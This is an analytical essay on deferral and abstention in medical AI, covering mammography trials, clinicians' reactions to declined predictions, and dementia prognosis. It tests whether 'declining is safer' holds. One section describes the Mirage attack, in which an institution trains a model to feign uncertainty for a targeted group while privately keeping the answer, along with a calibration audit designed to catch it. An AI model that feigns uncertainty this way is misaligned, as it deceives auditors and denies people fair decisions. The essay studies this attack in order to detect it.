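It doesn't need the medical images. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral*, explain how CoDoC turns this information into a rule:

1. The researchers choose the score above which the diagnostic model's answer counts as "disease".
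2. CoDoC estimates how common each score is among past cases, depending on whether the disease was present and whether the clinician reported it.
3. For each score, it calculates how much better the clinician does than the model. The researchers set a weight that determines how much sensitivity matters compared with specificity.
4. It defers new cases whose scores fall in the range where the clinician does better.

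With made-up figures, and equal weight for all errors, the result might look like this:

| Model's score | Model right | Clinician right | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 99% | 97% | Use the model |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | 78% | 90% | Defer |
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 62% | 60% | Use the model |
| 0.6 to 1 | 93% | 91% | Use the model |

The third row shows how deferral differs from abstention. The model is least reliable there, but the clinician is no better.

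The second step is difficult when the disease is rare. One of the American data sets had only 26 cancers for CoDoC to learn from. With so few, many different cut-offs give the same results on past cases, so those cases can't show which will work best on new ones. CoDoC deals with this by smoothing, which spreads the weight of each past case over nearby scores. Smoothing helped when there were fewer than about 1,000 cases. On the large UK data set, a plain search for the best cut-offs worked almost as well.

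The main test used mammograms from 25,856 women screened in England between 2012 and 2015, of whom 414 had confirmed breast cancer within 39 months. In the UK, two readers examine each mammogram, and a third may settle disagreements.

| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| First reader alone | 62.7% | 92.8% |
| Model alone | 64.9% | 93.9% |
| Double reading | 67.6% | 96.1% |
| CoDoC, deferring to double reading | 68.3% | 96.9% |
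| CoDoC, deferring to the first reader | 64.4% | 96.5% |

Dvijotham and colleagues report that CoDoC, when it deferred to double reading, produced 25% fewer false positives than double reading alone and missed no more cancers. It also cut the readers' workload by 66%, from 2.1 readings per woman to 0.7. The specificities in the table imply a smaller drop in false positives of about a fifth, from 3.9% to 3.1% of healthy women.

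The researchers also write that CoDoC with a single reader was more accurate than double reading. In the table, at one setting, it raised slightly fewer false alarms than double reading but found about 13 fewer of the 414 cancers. At another setting, it found more cancers but raised about twice as many false alarms as double reading. Neither setting is clearly better than double reading.

A second test used chest X-rays from nearly 24,000 people in Bangladesh to decide who needed a laboratory test for tuberculosis. CoDoC improved three of five commercial AI systems, raising specificity by 1.7 to 5.0 percentage points. It did not improve the two strongest systems, which were already much better than the radiologists. The researchers checked whether a better rule could have improved those two by letting CoDoC use up to ten separate score ranges and learn from the test cases themselves. Even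 with this unfair advantage, it gained almost nothing. A hospital could run the same check on its own records before paying for a deferral system.

All these results come from simulations in which the "deferred" readings were opinions that clinicians had given years earlier, without AI. In real use, clinicians would know that the software had passed the case on to them, and they would see few easy cases.

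### A safety net in German breast screening

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) tested a system of this kind in everyday use. The system had already done well in a test on old mammograms. In that test, according to AuntMinnie's *Radiologists and AI*, the software alone had a sensitivity of 84.6% and a specificity of 91.3%, both worse than the average radiologist's 87.2% and 93.4%. The software and radiologist together reached 89.8% and 94.4%.

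The new study, called PRAIM, included 461,818 women aged 50 to 69 at 12 German screening sites between 2021 and 2023. Two radiologists read each mammogram, and if either found it suspicious, a conference decided whether to recall the woman for further tests. The software sorted the mammograms into three groups:

- **Normal.** It tagged 59.4% of the mammograms in the AI group as normal.
- **Highly suspicious.** For 1.5%, it activated a "safety net". If a radiologist judged one of these mammograms unsuspicious, an alert marked the suspicious area and asked the radiologist to reconsider.
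- **No label.** It made no prediction for the remaining 39%.

The radiologists still read every mammogram, including those the software tagged normal. They gave their own opinion before any alert appeared, which made it harder for the software to influence them.

The researchers estimate that radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6%. The safety net alert appeared 2,233 times. Radiologists accepted it 1,077 times, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. They also found 20 cancers among the 154,891 mammograms in the AI group that the software had tagged normal.

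PRAIM was not a randomised trial. Radiologists chose for each mammogram whether to use the software, and some preferred to use it for mammograms tagged normal and their old viewer for the rest. Before the researchers corrected for this statistically, the recall rate was higher with the software (44.5 per 1,000 women against 38.4). After the correction, it was slightly lower (37.4 against 38.3). The claim that the software found more cancers without more recalls therefore depends on the correction being right. Three of the authors work for Vara, the company that makes the software.

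Screening with the software found one extra cancer per 1,000 women, and about six in ten of these extra cancers were ductal carcinoma in situ, in which abnormal cells have not spread beyond the milk ducts. Some of these would never have caused harm, so finding them can lead to unnecessary treatment. It will take two to three more years of follow-up to learn whether the software also reduces interval cancers, which appear between one screening and the next.

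The researchers also calculated that if nobody had read the mammograms tagged normal, detection would still have been 16.7% higher than without the software, and recalls 15.0% lower. There would have been 56.7% fewer mammograms to read, but the time saved would have been smaller, because deferred cases usually take longer than average. Radiologists spent an average of 39 seconds on a mammogram tagged normal and 67 seconds on any other, so dropping the 59.4% tagged normal in the AI group would have removed only about 46% of the reading time.

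### Mammograms that no radiologist reads

A Spanish trial published in *Nature Medicine* in March 2026 tested this next step. According to OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis*, Elías-Cabot and colleagues assessed 31,301 women in Córdoba both by ordinary double reading and with software that gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. The software automatically labelled examinations scoring 1 to 7 as normal, and two radiologists read the rest with its help.

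| | Double reading | Software first |
|---|---|---|
| Examinations that radiologists read | 31,301 | 11,384 (36.4%) |
| Cancers found | 198 | 228 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.3 | 7.3 |
| Women recalled | 4.8% | 5.5% |

The software-first strategy found 15% more cancers but recalled nearly 15% more women, which exceeded the 5% increase in recalls that the researchers had decided in advance to accept. About 13% of recalled women had cancer under either strategy, which works out at roughly 220 extra recalls for 30 extra cancers found.

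Double reading found 24 cancers that the software-first strategy missed. The software had labelled 11 of these low-risk, so no radiologist would have seen them. It had passed the other 13, more than half, to two radiologists, who missed them even with the software's help.

The 11 cancers amount to about one in every 1,800 examinations the software cleared. Radiologists caught them because every woman also had an ordinary double reading. In routine use, such cancers would probably go unnoticed until the woman had symptoms or came back two years later. Nine of the 11 were in examinations by tomosynthesis, which builds a layered image of the breast from several X-rays. Allegretto reports in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* that the researchers want more studies of tomosynthesis and of the legal and safety questions. The trial can't show how many interval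 cancers each strategy would leave, because every woman received both.

Software can rate a mammogram as low risk and still be uncertain about it. Verboom and colleagues (2025) based their rule on uncertainty, letting software decide about a mammogram only when it was confident. In this Dutch study, radiologists still had to read 61.9% of examinations, according to HealthManagement's *AI guided hybrid reading maintains mammography accuracy*, and detection and recall were comparable to those under ordinary double reading. One of the researchers told RSNA, the radiology society, that some women might one day go home without a radiologist seeing their mammogram, but "we're not there yet".

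The best evidence on interval cancers comes from a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,915 women to AI-supported screening or double reading. In the AI group, one radiologist read the low-risk mammograms and two read the high-risk ones. The rate of interval cancers was 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the double-reading group, according to ICT&Health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers*. The difference is about 11 women, which is small but enough to conclude that AI-supported screening was not worse. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload* reports that the radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%. The trial is good evidence for having one radiologist instead of two read low-risk mammograms, but it didn't test having no radiologist read them.

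### How clinicians react when a model declines

Simulations of deferral usually assume that clinicians handle a declined case as they would have without AI. Other simulations use invented rules for how clinicians behave. Under one rule in *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions*, for example, simulated clinicians accept every prediction for older or sicker patients and 20% of predictions for other patients.

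*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested the usual assumption on 259 clinicians from nine US states. The clinicians read descriptions of patients in hospital with severe breathing problems and decided which treatments to give. Each patient could have any combination of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

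Each clinician first handled three cases without AI and then six with it. Half of those six included at least one condition for which the AI's prediction was likely to mislead. One group of clinicians saw all the predictions. For the other group, the misleading ones were replaced by the message "the model defers to you". The results for these conditions were:

| | No AI | Predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
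|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments not given | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding the bad predictions prevented the increase in unneeded treatments but not the increase in missed treatments. When the AI declined to make a prediction, clinicians failed to give a needed treatment 42% of the time, compared with 31% without AI. The drop in overall accuracy from 62% to 55% could be due to chance, but the increase in missed treatments probably isn't.

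One explanation is that clinicians took a missing prediction as a sign that the patient probably didn't have the condition. This would be surprising, because they had all ticked a box confirming that the AI "may or may not believe the patient has the condition". Another is that the predictions still on the screen drew attention away from the condition that had no prediction. If a patient had a high score for pneumonia and a blank for heart failure, pneumonia might come to mind more easily. Only the first explanation would apply to a model that predicts dementia alone.

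Experience with decision support tools may help clinicians when the AI declines to answer. Among clinicians who had never used such a tool at work, the rate of missed treatments was 13 percentage points higher when the AI declined than when there was no AI, compared with 2 points higher among those who had. But the experienced group was also older and included more physicians, so experience may not explain the difference.

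The study has important limits. The researchers used the true diagnoses to choose which predictions to withhold, and about 89% of the withheld predictions were wrong. A real system wouldn't have the true diagnoses and would withhold many more correct predictions. The clinicians always assessed the cases without AI first, so tiredness could have affected the comparison. They were also answering an online survey, so missing a treatment couldn't harm a patient.

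A model that declines could still show its best guess. Bondi and colleagues tested this with 80 wildlife photographs that their AI had deferred. People saw some photographs with no message, some with the AI's guess, some with a note that the AI had deferred, and some with both. The note alone significantly improved their accuracy. But the researchers had chosen equal numbers of each type of right and wrong guess, so the guesses were right only half the time. A real model's guesses on deferred cases are usually somewhat better than that, so showing them might do less harm.

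Wrong guesses can also mislead people who have already read the evidence correctly. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* describes a simulation in which trainee radiologists assessed breast images alongside an AI's estimate of risk. When the estimate was wrong, trainees still recommended what it implied in 19.4% of the cases where they had put the image in the correct category of suspicion.

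A memory clinic could reduce both problems by having the doctor record an opinion before seeing the model's output, as the radiologists in PRAIM did before a safety net alert. Instead of leaving the result blank, it could also show a message such as "The model cannot predict whether this patient will develop dementia. This is not a low-risk result." Nobody appears to have tested such a message with doctors who treat people with MCI.

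### When the model gives several classes

A conformal predictor indicates uncertainty by returning a set of more than one class. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) analysed how people could use such a set and concluded that there is no single best way.

The problem is that a prediction set doesn't indicate which of its classes is more likely. Chow's rule can't be applied to a set, so the doctor needs another strategy. Hullman and colleagues describe several that people use or might use:

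- They form their own opinion first and check whether it is in the set.
- They consider only the classes in the set.
- They treat every class in the set as equally likely.
- They choose the action whose worst possible result is least bad.

The last strategy is best for someone who knows only the set and wants to limit the worst case. If the set contains both "stable" and "will progress", predicting "stable" could incur the earlier penalty of 10 for a missed progressor, and predicting "will progress" could incur the penalty of 2 for a false alarm. The penalty for declining is only 0.5, so a cautious doctor would decline and order more tests.

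If no further test is available, the same strategy treats everyone with a two-class set as a future dementia patient. For someone with a 10% probability of progression, this has an expected loss of 1.8, compared with 1.0 for predicting "stable", so the doctor would do better using the probability than the set.

Sets are more useful when there are many possible diagnoses, because they shorten the list. A doctor can also check whether a set includes a dangerous condition before prescribing a drug that would make it worse.

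The measured benefits are small even with many classes. Hullman and colleagues cite an experiment in which people labelled images using either prediction sets or a list of the most likely classes with their probabilities. The sets improved accuracy by only 4 percentage points in the conditions that favoured them most. Doctors also often have information that the model lacks, such as how a patient behaved during the appointment, and a guarantee based only on the model's data doesn't account for it.

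### A memory clinic with 500 patients a year

Breast screening programmes already have radiologists to read the deferred mammograms, and a biopsy can settle most suspicious cases within weeks. A memory clinic trying to predict dementia has neither advantage.

Suppose a clinic assesses 500 people with MCI each year. If its model had to classify everyone, it would be wrong about 98 of them, at the error rate of the ordinary naive Bayes ensemble in the 2018 Lisbon study. The table uses coverage levels of 75%, 50% and 25%, with error rates of 15%, 11% and 8% among those classified. These figures are close to the Lisbon results at credibility thresholds of 0.75, 0.85 and 0.95, if the unclear column in that paper gives percentages. Each unclassified person needs one extra specialist appointment, and the clinic can offer 200 a year (four a week for 50 weeks).

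| | 75% coverage | 50% coverage | 25% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| People given a class | 375 | 250 | 125 |
| Wrong predictions | 56 | 28 | 10 |
| People left unclassified | 125 | 250 | 375 |
| Appointments needed per week | 2.5 | 5 | 7.5 |
| People waiting after one year | 0 | 50 | 175 |
| Wait for the last person in the queue | None | 12.5 weeks | 44 weeks |

The clinic can keep up only if coverage is at least 60%. Below that, the queue grows every year. At 25% coverage, the queue would reach 350 people after two years, a wait of 88 weeks.

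As in the Lisbon study, the gains shrink as the classifier declines more cases. Leaving the first 125 people unclassified avoids 42 wrong predictions, but leaving the last 125 unclassified avoids only 18.

These are errors that the model no longer makes, but the specialist will make some too. The next table adds the two together, assuming that the specialist has the same error rate with unclassified people at every level of coverage:

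| Specialist's error rate | Total errors at 75% coverage | At 50% | At 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 75 | 66 | 66 |
| 25% | 87 | 91 | 104 |

If the specialist is wrong about 15% of the deferred patients, deferral prevents up to a third of the 98 errors, and lowering coverage below 50% prevents no more. If the specialist is wrong about 25%, the best of the three options is the one that defers the fewest patients, and 25% coverage would lead to more errors than having the model classify everyone.

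The clinic may instead ask unclassified people to come back in a year. Suppose they return up to twice, and the model declines the same share each time. By the third year, the clinic would do 656 assessments a year at 75% coverage, 875 at 50% and 1,156 at 25%. Some people's results would become clearer as their condition changed, but others would develop dementia while they waited. If the model predicts the next three years, somebody who waits 44 weeks for an answer has lived through more than a quarter of that period.

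## The argument that declining is safer, premise by premise

In the memory-clinic example, whether declining helped depended on how well the specialist did with the people left over. The claim that declining makes care safer therefore depends on much more than the model. At its strongest, the argument runs:

1. A wrong prediction harms a patient more than no prediction.
2. The model is most doubtful about the patients it would get wrong.
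3. Patients left unclassified receive care at least as good as a prediction would have brought them.
4. Clinicians do not put too much trust in the predictions that remain.
5. Whoever sets the threshold sets it, and keeps it, for the patients' benefit.

Therefore a model that declines when in doubt makes care safer than the same model would if it had to classify everyone.

Most published research tests only whether a classifier is more likely to be wrong when it is uncertain. The other premises are about patients, clinicians and institutions, and there is much less evidence for them.

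### A wrong prognosis and a missing one

Declining should be compared with making a doubtful prediction. If the model by Korolev and colleagues had classified the people it left as ambiguous, it would have been wrong about roughly 39% of them, so declining is better for them only if giving no answer is less than about 39% as bad as giving a wrong one.

In mild cognitive impairment (MCI), the possible harms differ in kind:

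| | Harm to the person | How the mistake comes to light |
|---|---|---|
| False "stable" | Less time to plan, and perhaps a missed chance of early treatment | Symptoms get worse |
| False "will progress" | Distress, and perhaps a drug that can cause bleeding in the brain | Perhaps never |
| Delayed answer | The same losses as after a false "stable", but for a shorter time | There is no mistake, but someone has to return to the question |

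A false "will progress" can go unnoticed because a person who takes a drug and stays stable looks like a success for the drug. It also does harm even if the person is never treated. In the survey by Vermeulen and colleagues, a high predicted risk lowered the value people put on life with MCI three times as much as a low one raised it. Someone with an even chance of either result would therefore lose on average by hearing the result, which favours declining.

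The harm from a false "stable" depends on how well the drugs work, and the evidence on that conflicts. Worst Pills, Best Pills' *Cochrane Review* describes a 2026 analysis of 17 trials with 20,342 participants, which found that antibodies against amyloid had "trivial" effects on cognition and dementia severity at 18 months. This result is an average over a whole class of drugs, so it may understate the effect of the best ones. Deutsches Ärzteblatt's *Morbus Alzheimer* (2026) reports that the effect of lecanemab may last for five years.

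A wrong prediction of "stable" can make a patient miss out on lecanemab or donanemab only if their health service offers the drugs. NICE, which advises England's National Health Service on which treatments to fund, rejected both, though the manufacturers were still in talks with it in July 2026 (Marshall, 2026, *Pharmaceutical companies in talks with NICE about access to Alzheimer's drugs*).

*Investigational Alzheimer's drug slows rate of cognitive decline, study suggests* (Bone, 2026) reports that a drug slowed decline in some cognitive functions by more than half over two years in a phase II trial, though such results often shrink in larger trials. A more effective drug would make missing a progressor more harmful, but it would also make waiting more harmful. If both harms doubled in the earlier example, the lower cut-off would stay at 5% and the upper one would fall from 75% to 50%. The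 model should then decline less often and predict "will progress" for more people.

The delay also has to be short. Lombardo and colleagues report that the 85 people in the INTERCEPTOR project who developed Alzheimer's dementia did so after an average of 1.4 years. Waiting a year for an answer would use up about 70% of that time. If nobody reassesses a progressor who got no answer, that person ends up no better off than one who was wrongly classified as "stable".

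### Whether doubt tracks errors

This premise has the best support. In the dementia studies, the error rate fell when models could decline, by half in some studies. But declining can't remove the errors a model makes with high confidence, and those can become more common when the scanner or the mix of patients changes.

Published results are also a weak guide to how a model will perform elsewhere. The review *Limited generalizability and high risk of bias in multivariable models* found both problems even after excluding models developed on fewer than 100 people or never validated internally.

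A hospital can check the premise itself, sometimes without waiting years for new results. If it kept the right measurements, it can run the model on people it assessed four years ago and draw the risk–coverage curve from what happened to them. Those patients may differ from today's, but if the model's uncertainty doesn't track its errors on them, it is unlikely to track them on new patients.

### What unclassified patients get instead

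Pereira and colleagues argued in 2020 that clinicians predicting Alzheimer's disease would rather have fewer errors than more predictions. A clinician could withhold judgement when a prediction is unreliable, and use the reliable ones to select high-risk people for clinical trials. They presented the claim about clinicians' preferences as their own view and cited no survey of clinicians. In 2018 the same group had suggested further examinations for people the model couldn't classify.

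The obvious objection is that a tool that gives no prognosis for most patients is of little use. At the strictest threshold, the group's ensemble of conformal predictors classified only 14% of people in Lisbon. At that rate, a clinic that sees 500 people a year would give 70 of them a prognosis, and the other 430 would take the same tests without getting one. The researchers accept that the number of people left without a prognosis "still warrants considerations".

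Whether this matters depends on how the classifier is used. Researchers recruiting for a trial only need enough people who are likely to progress to dementia and can ignore the rest, but a clinic has to do something for every patient. Still, most clinics don't currently give people with MCI an individual prognosis, so a tool that gives one to 70 of them leaves the other 430 no worse off, as long as nobody takes the lack of a prediction as a good prognosis.

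The case for further tests is stronger in Lisbon than it would be in many places. The Lisbon models used little besides cognitive tests, so a scan or a spinal fluid test would add information they didn't have. INTERCEPTOR's results show roughly how much. A low ratio of amyloid to tau in spinal fluid was 1.81 times as common among people who developed Alzheimer's dementia as among the others. A normal ratio was only 0.35 times as common. For an unclassified person whose chance of progression is 50%, the test would do this:

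| Result | Odds of progression | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Before the test | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| Abnormal ratio | 1.81 to 1 | 64% |
| Normal ratio | 0.35 to 1 | 26% |

With cut-offs at 30% and 70%, a normal result would be enough to predict "stable", but an abnormal one would leave the person unclassified. The calculation also favours the test, because it assumes that the result is independent of all the information already in the model. None of the biological tests in INTERCEPTOR did much better. For each of them, fewer than half of the people with an abnormal result developed Alzheimer's dementia within three years.

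Combining tests helps more. In INTERCEPTOR, a measure of how well the model ranked people rose from 0.76, with routine clinical information and a short cognitive test, to 0.82 when the researchers added spinal fluid, MRI and EEG. But the people who most need further tests may be the least likely to complete them. The 50 participants with at least one missing result were about two years older than the rest, had less schooling and more often had other illnesses (61.7% against 36.0%). Most of the results were missing for logistical reasons, which would also arise in an ordinary clinic.

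Specialist time is also scarce. *Review board improves access to anti-amyloid therapies* (Arrajj, 2026) reports a warning that health systems need faster ways to review referrals as demand for the drugs grows. Sutter Health, a non-profit American health system, has set up a board that evaluates cases for general neurologists. A board like this could also take unclassified patients, but they would join the same queue as people waiting for treatment.

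This is the weakest premise for dementia, because none of the dementia studies tested whether a next step helped the unclassified people.

### Trust in the predictions that remain

When a model declines to classify some patients, clinicians may find its predictions about the others more believable. That would be dangerous if they stopped checking those predictions. In a typical memory clinic, three in ten confident predictions of "will progress" from the model by Korolev and colleagues would still be wrong.

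Whether extra trust cancels the benefit depends on how many errors declining removes. In the example of 100 patients, declining reduced errors among the classified patients from 20 to 8. If doctors normally catch half of a model's errors, 10 would get past them with forced prediction. With declining, at most 8 errors would get past them, even if they checked nothing.

The brain-tumour study leaves less room. Declining reduced the errors from 34 to 22. If doctors would have caught half of the 34, 17 would have got through, so they would have to catch at least 5 of the remaining 22 to do as well. (Neither calculation counts mistakes that doctors make about the declined cases.)

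Nobody seems to have measured whether declining raises trust in the other predictions. On related problems, Jabbour and colleagues showed that misleading predictions make clinicians' decisions worse and that clinicians may misread a missing prediction. A simple precaution is to print the error rate beside the class, for example "Of every 100 people with this result, about 30 do not develop dementia within three years".

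### Thresholds that serve someone else

A threshold can stop serving patients' interests even if everyone involved is honest. A manufacturer can make it stricter to advertise a lower error rate, and a hospital with too few specialists can loosen it to shorten the queue.

An institution could also deliberately misuse the option to decline. *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical lender that wants to avoid certain applicants without openly rejecting them. The lender labels them "uncertain" and puts them through a long, demanding review until many give up, so regulators see few rejections. A health insurer could do the same to people who qualify for an expensive drug.

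To show that this is feasible, the researchers built an attack called Mirage. For most people, it trains a neural network in the usual way. For the targeted group, it trains the network towards a low confidence that still slightly favours the correct class:

target confidence = ε + (1 − ε) / C

C is the number of classes, and the institution chooses ε. With two classes and ε = 0.2, the target is 60%, so with a threshold of 70% the classifier would decline to answer for nearly everyone in the group. The institution still knows which answer is more likely and can use that answer privately.

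An audit of accuracy would miss this kind of attack. In a test on loan data, the attack targeted people under 35 with poor credit scores who wanted a loan for home improvements, about 2% of the total. Overall accuracy was 91.7% before the attack and 91.8% after it, and accuracy within the targeted group didn't fall either.

The attack does leave a trace in calibration, because the network is right far more often than its stated confidence implies. The proposed check looks for that trace:

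1. An auditor supplies reference cases whose true outcomes are known.
2. The institution commits to one fixed model and runs it on those cases.
3. It proves that the gap between confidence and accuracy stays below a public limit at every level of confidence.

The proof uses a cryptographic technique, the zero-knowledge proof, which lets the institution show that it did the calculation correctly without revealing the model.

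Suppose a model reports 60% confidence for each of 100 reference patients. For 50 of them this is accurate, and the model is correct for 30. The other 50 belong to a targeted group, and the model is correct for 45. Its overall accuracy is therefore 75%, which is 15 percentage points above its stated confidence, and an auditor would notice the gap. If the reference set held the same first 50 patients but only 5 from the targeted group, accuracy would be about 63% and the gap would shrink to 3 points. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that the check works only if the reference cases include enough of the people at risk.

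Failing the check doesn't prove abuse, because many models built in good faith are badly calibrated. The researchers say that a failure should lead to further investigation. Larger models take longer to check. Each reference case took 0.42 seconds for the loan model but about 333 seconds for a network that analyses photographs of faces. At those rates, 1,000 cases would take seven minutes for the loan model and almost four days for the network. Most dementia models are small enough to check quickly, but an auditor would need reference patients whose outcomes took years to emerge.

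An institution can pass this check and still treat people unfairly. It can report accurate probabilities but choose a needlessly strict threshold, or send unclassified people to a service with no available appointments. The check also doesn't work for a credibility threshold, because credibility isn't the probability that a prediction is correct. A regulator would also need to know how many people in each group go unclassified, how long they wait and what care they eventually get.

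### Reporting a risk without a class

The main alternative to declining is to give every patient a calibrated risk instead of a class. Every patient then gets an answer and can decide what level of risk matters to them.

INTERCEPTOR's model works this way. It adds up eight weighted items: sex, age, family history, everyday functioning, a 30-point cognitive test, the spinal fluid ratio, the volume of the left hippocampus and an EEG measure. The total, B, gives the risk of Alzheimer's dementia within three years:

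risk = 1 − 0.139^(e^B)

Lombardo and colleagues also published it as a nomogram, a printed chart that a doctor can use with a pencil.

One example is a woman of 74 with a family history of dementia, whose other results match the average for people who progressed. Her risk is 46% if she scores 28 on the cognitive test and 41% if she scores 29. The project's high-risk group starts at 44%, so a single point determines whether she is in it. A doctor who sees the two percentages would treat them as nearly the same.

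The updated ABIDE model by van der Veere and colleagues gives a risk that grows over time. They used data from 2,413 people in seven cohorts and tested the model by repeatedly leaving out one cohort and predicting its outcomes from the others. The predicted risks matched the observed ones well, apart from a slight overestimate for people at low risk.

Both models describe groups better than they tell individuals apart. The usual measure of the latter is the C-index, a version of the AUC that accounts for who develops dementia sooner.

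| | ABIDE, updated | INTERCEPTOR |
|---|---|---|
| C-index | 0.70 | 0.82 (0.78 after correction for optimism) |
| C-index among people with amyloid | 0.63 | 0.77 (those eligible for lecanemab) |
| Tested on cohorts left out of training | Yes | Not yet |

The INTERCEPTOR figures come from the people on whom the researchers built the model, so the gap between the columns probably overstates its advantage.

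The ABIDE researchers conclude that everyone with amyloid has a substantial risk of dementia, so the model is more useful for estimating when they will develop it than whether they will. The predicted median time to dementia ranges from 2.0 years in the highest-risk group to 7.4 years in the lowest. But the average error for an individual with amyloid was about two and a half years, which is too large for someone with a prediction of 2.8 years to plan around it.

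Pereira and colleagues criticised the original ABIDE model, arguing that a probability near 50% is uninformative and leaves the patient as an "unpredictable" case. Such a probability doesn't help in choosing a class, but it can still inform the patient. In a clinic where 30% of people progress, someone told "50%" learns that their risk is well above average, which may be reason enough to arrange a power of attorney or come back in six months. They would not learn this if the model answered "no class".

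A risk figure is therefore more useful when the decision is personal, the options are flexible and someone has time to explain the number, such as when planning, deciding how soon to return or discussing a treatment. It is less useful when the model's data included no similar patients, because a formula produces a percentage for anybody. Declining is still the right response in those cases. A clinic can combine the two approaches by showing a risk to most people and withholding it from those who don't resemble the patients in the data.

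### When a decision still needs a cut-off

If doctors use a risk figure to decide whether to give a drug, someone must still choose a cut-off. A health service that pays for treatment also needs a rule that treats similar people alike.

Lombardo and colleagues raise the possibility of restricting the new drugs to people at high risk, and applied their 44% cut-off to the 178 participants who would have qualified for lecanemab. The numbers below follow from the sensitivity and the share of correct high-risk predictions that they report:

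| | Treat all 178 | Treat only those at 44% or above |
|---|---|---|
| People treated | 178 | 67 |
| Treated, but would not have developed Alzheimer's dementia within three years | About 119 | About 24 |
| Progressors left untreated | 0 | About 16 |

The cut-off would spare about 95 people a treatment they may not have needed, but would withhold it from 16 who progressed. Some of the 95 would have developed dementia later, so they might have benefited too. The researchers hadn't planned this analysis in advance, and they had derived the cut-off from the same cohort.

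They set the 44% cutoff by dividing the predicted risks into quarters and calling the top quarter high-risk, without weighing the harm of each kind of error. A clinic that treats everyone above 44% and nobody below it acts as if a missed progressor were only about 1.3 times as bad as an unnecessary treatment (0.56 divided by 0.44). That may be reasonable if the drugs' benefits are as small as the Cochrane review suggests, but it would be hard to defend if a much better drug arrived.

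A clinic that uses cut-offs to decide treatment can still allow for uncertainty by treating people at high risk, reassuring those at low risk and arranging another test for those in between. This amounts to declining to classify the middle group, but the clinic can still tell them their risk.

### Leaving the final judgement to clinicians

Another response to these problems is to let the software advise and the clinician decide. Andrew Parsons and Adam Rodman, two American physicians, argue for this in a commentary summarized by UVA Research News in *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026). They accept that AI can already match or beat doctors at some diagnostic tasks. But choosing a treatment means choosing which risks a particular patient should accept, and they argue that this choice has no single correct answer. Many patients differ from the people in trials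 or want something the trials didn't measure. A doctor who departs from the standard answer for good reasons should be the one responsible for the result.

Two people with MCI and the same 46% risk may reasonably make opposite choices about a drug that requires regular infusions and brain scans if one lives alone far from a hospital and the other has a daughter who can drive. The model's inputs don't include these circumstances.

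The clinician's final say can fail as a safeguard, though. Parsons and Rodman themselves say that clinicians really own a decision only if they still reason about it and have a stake in the outcome. A doctor with ten minutes, no extra information and a confident prediction on the screen may simply agree with it. By signing, the doctor then becomes responsible for a threshold that somebody else chose, and the manufacturer and the hospital can avoid questions about it.

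Responsibility also works best when people find out they were wrong. A radiologist who recalls a woman for a biopsy usually learns the result within weeks. A doctor who tells someone with MCI that they will remain stable may not find out for years that this was wrong, and by then the patient may be under another doctor's care.

A hospital can at least measure whether its doctors are checking the model by counting how often they overrule it. It can do this within a month of installing the model, long before anyone knows which patients developed dementia. Suppose a model is wrong about 11% of the people it classifies, and doctors overrule 1% of its classifications. Even if the doctors are right every time, at least ten of every eleven errors go uncorrected.
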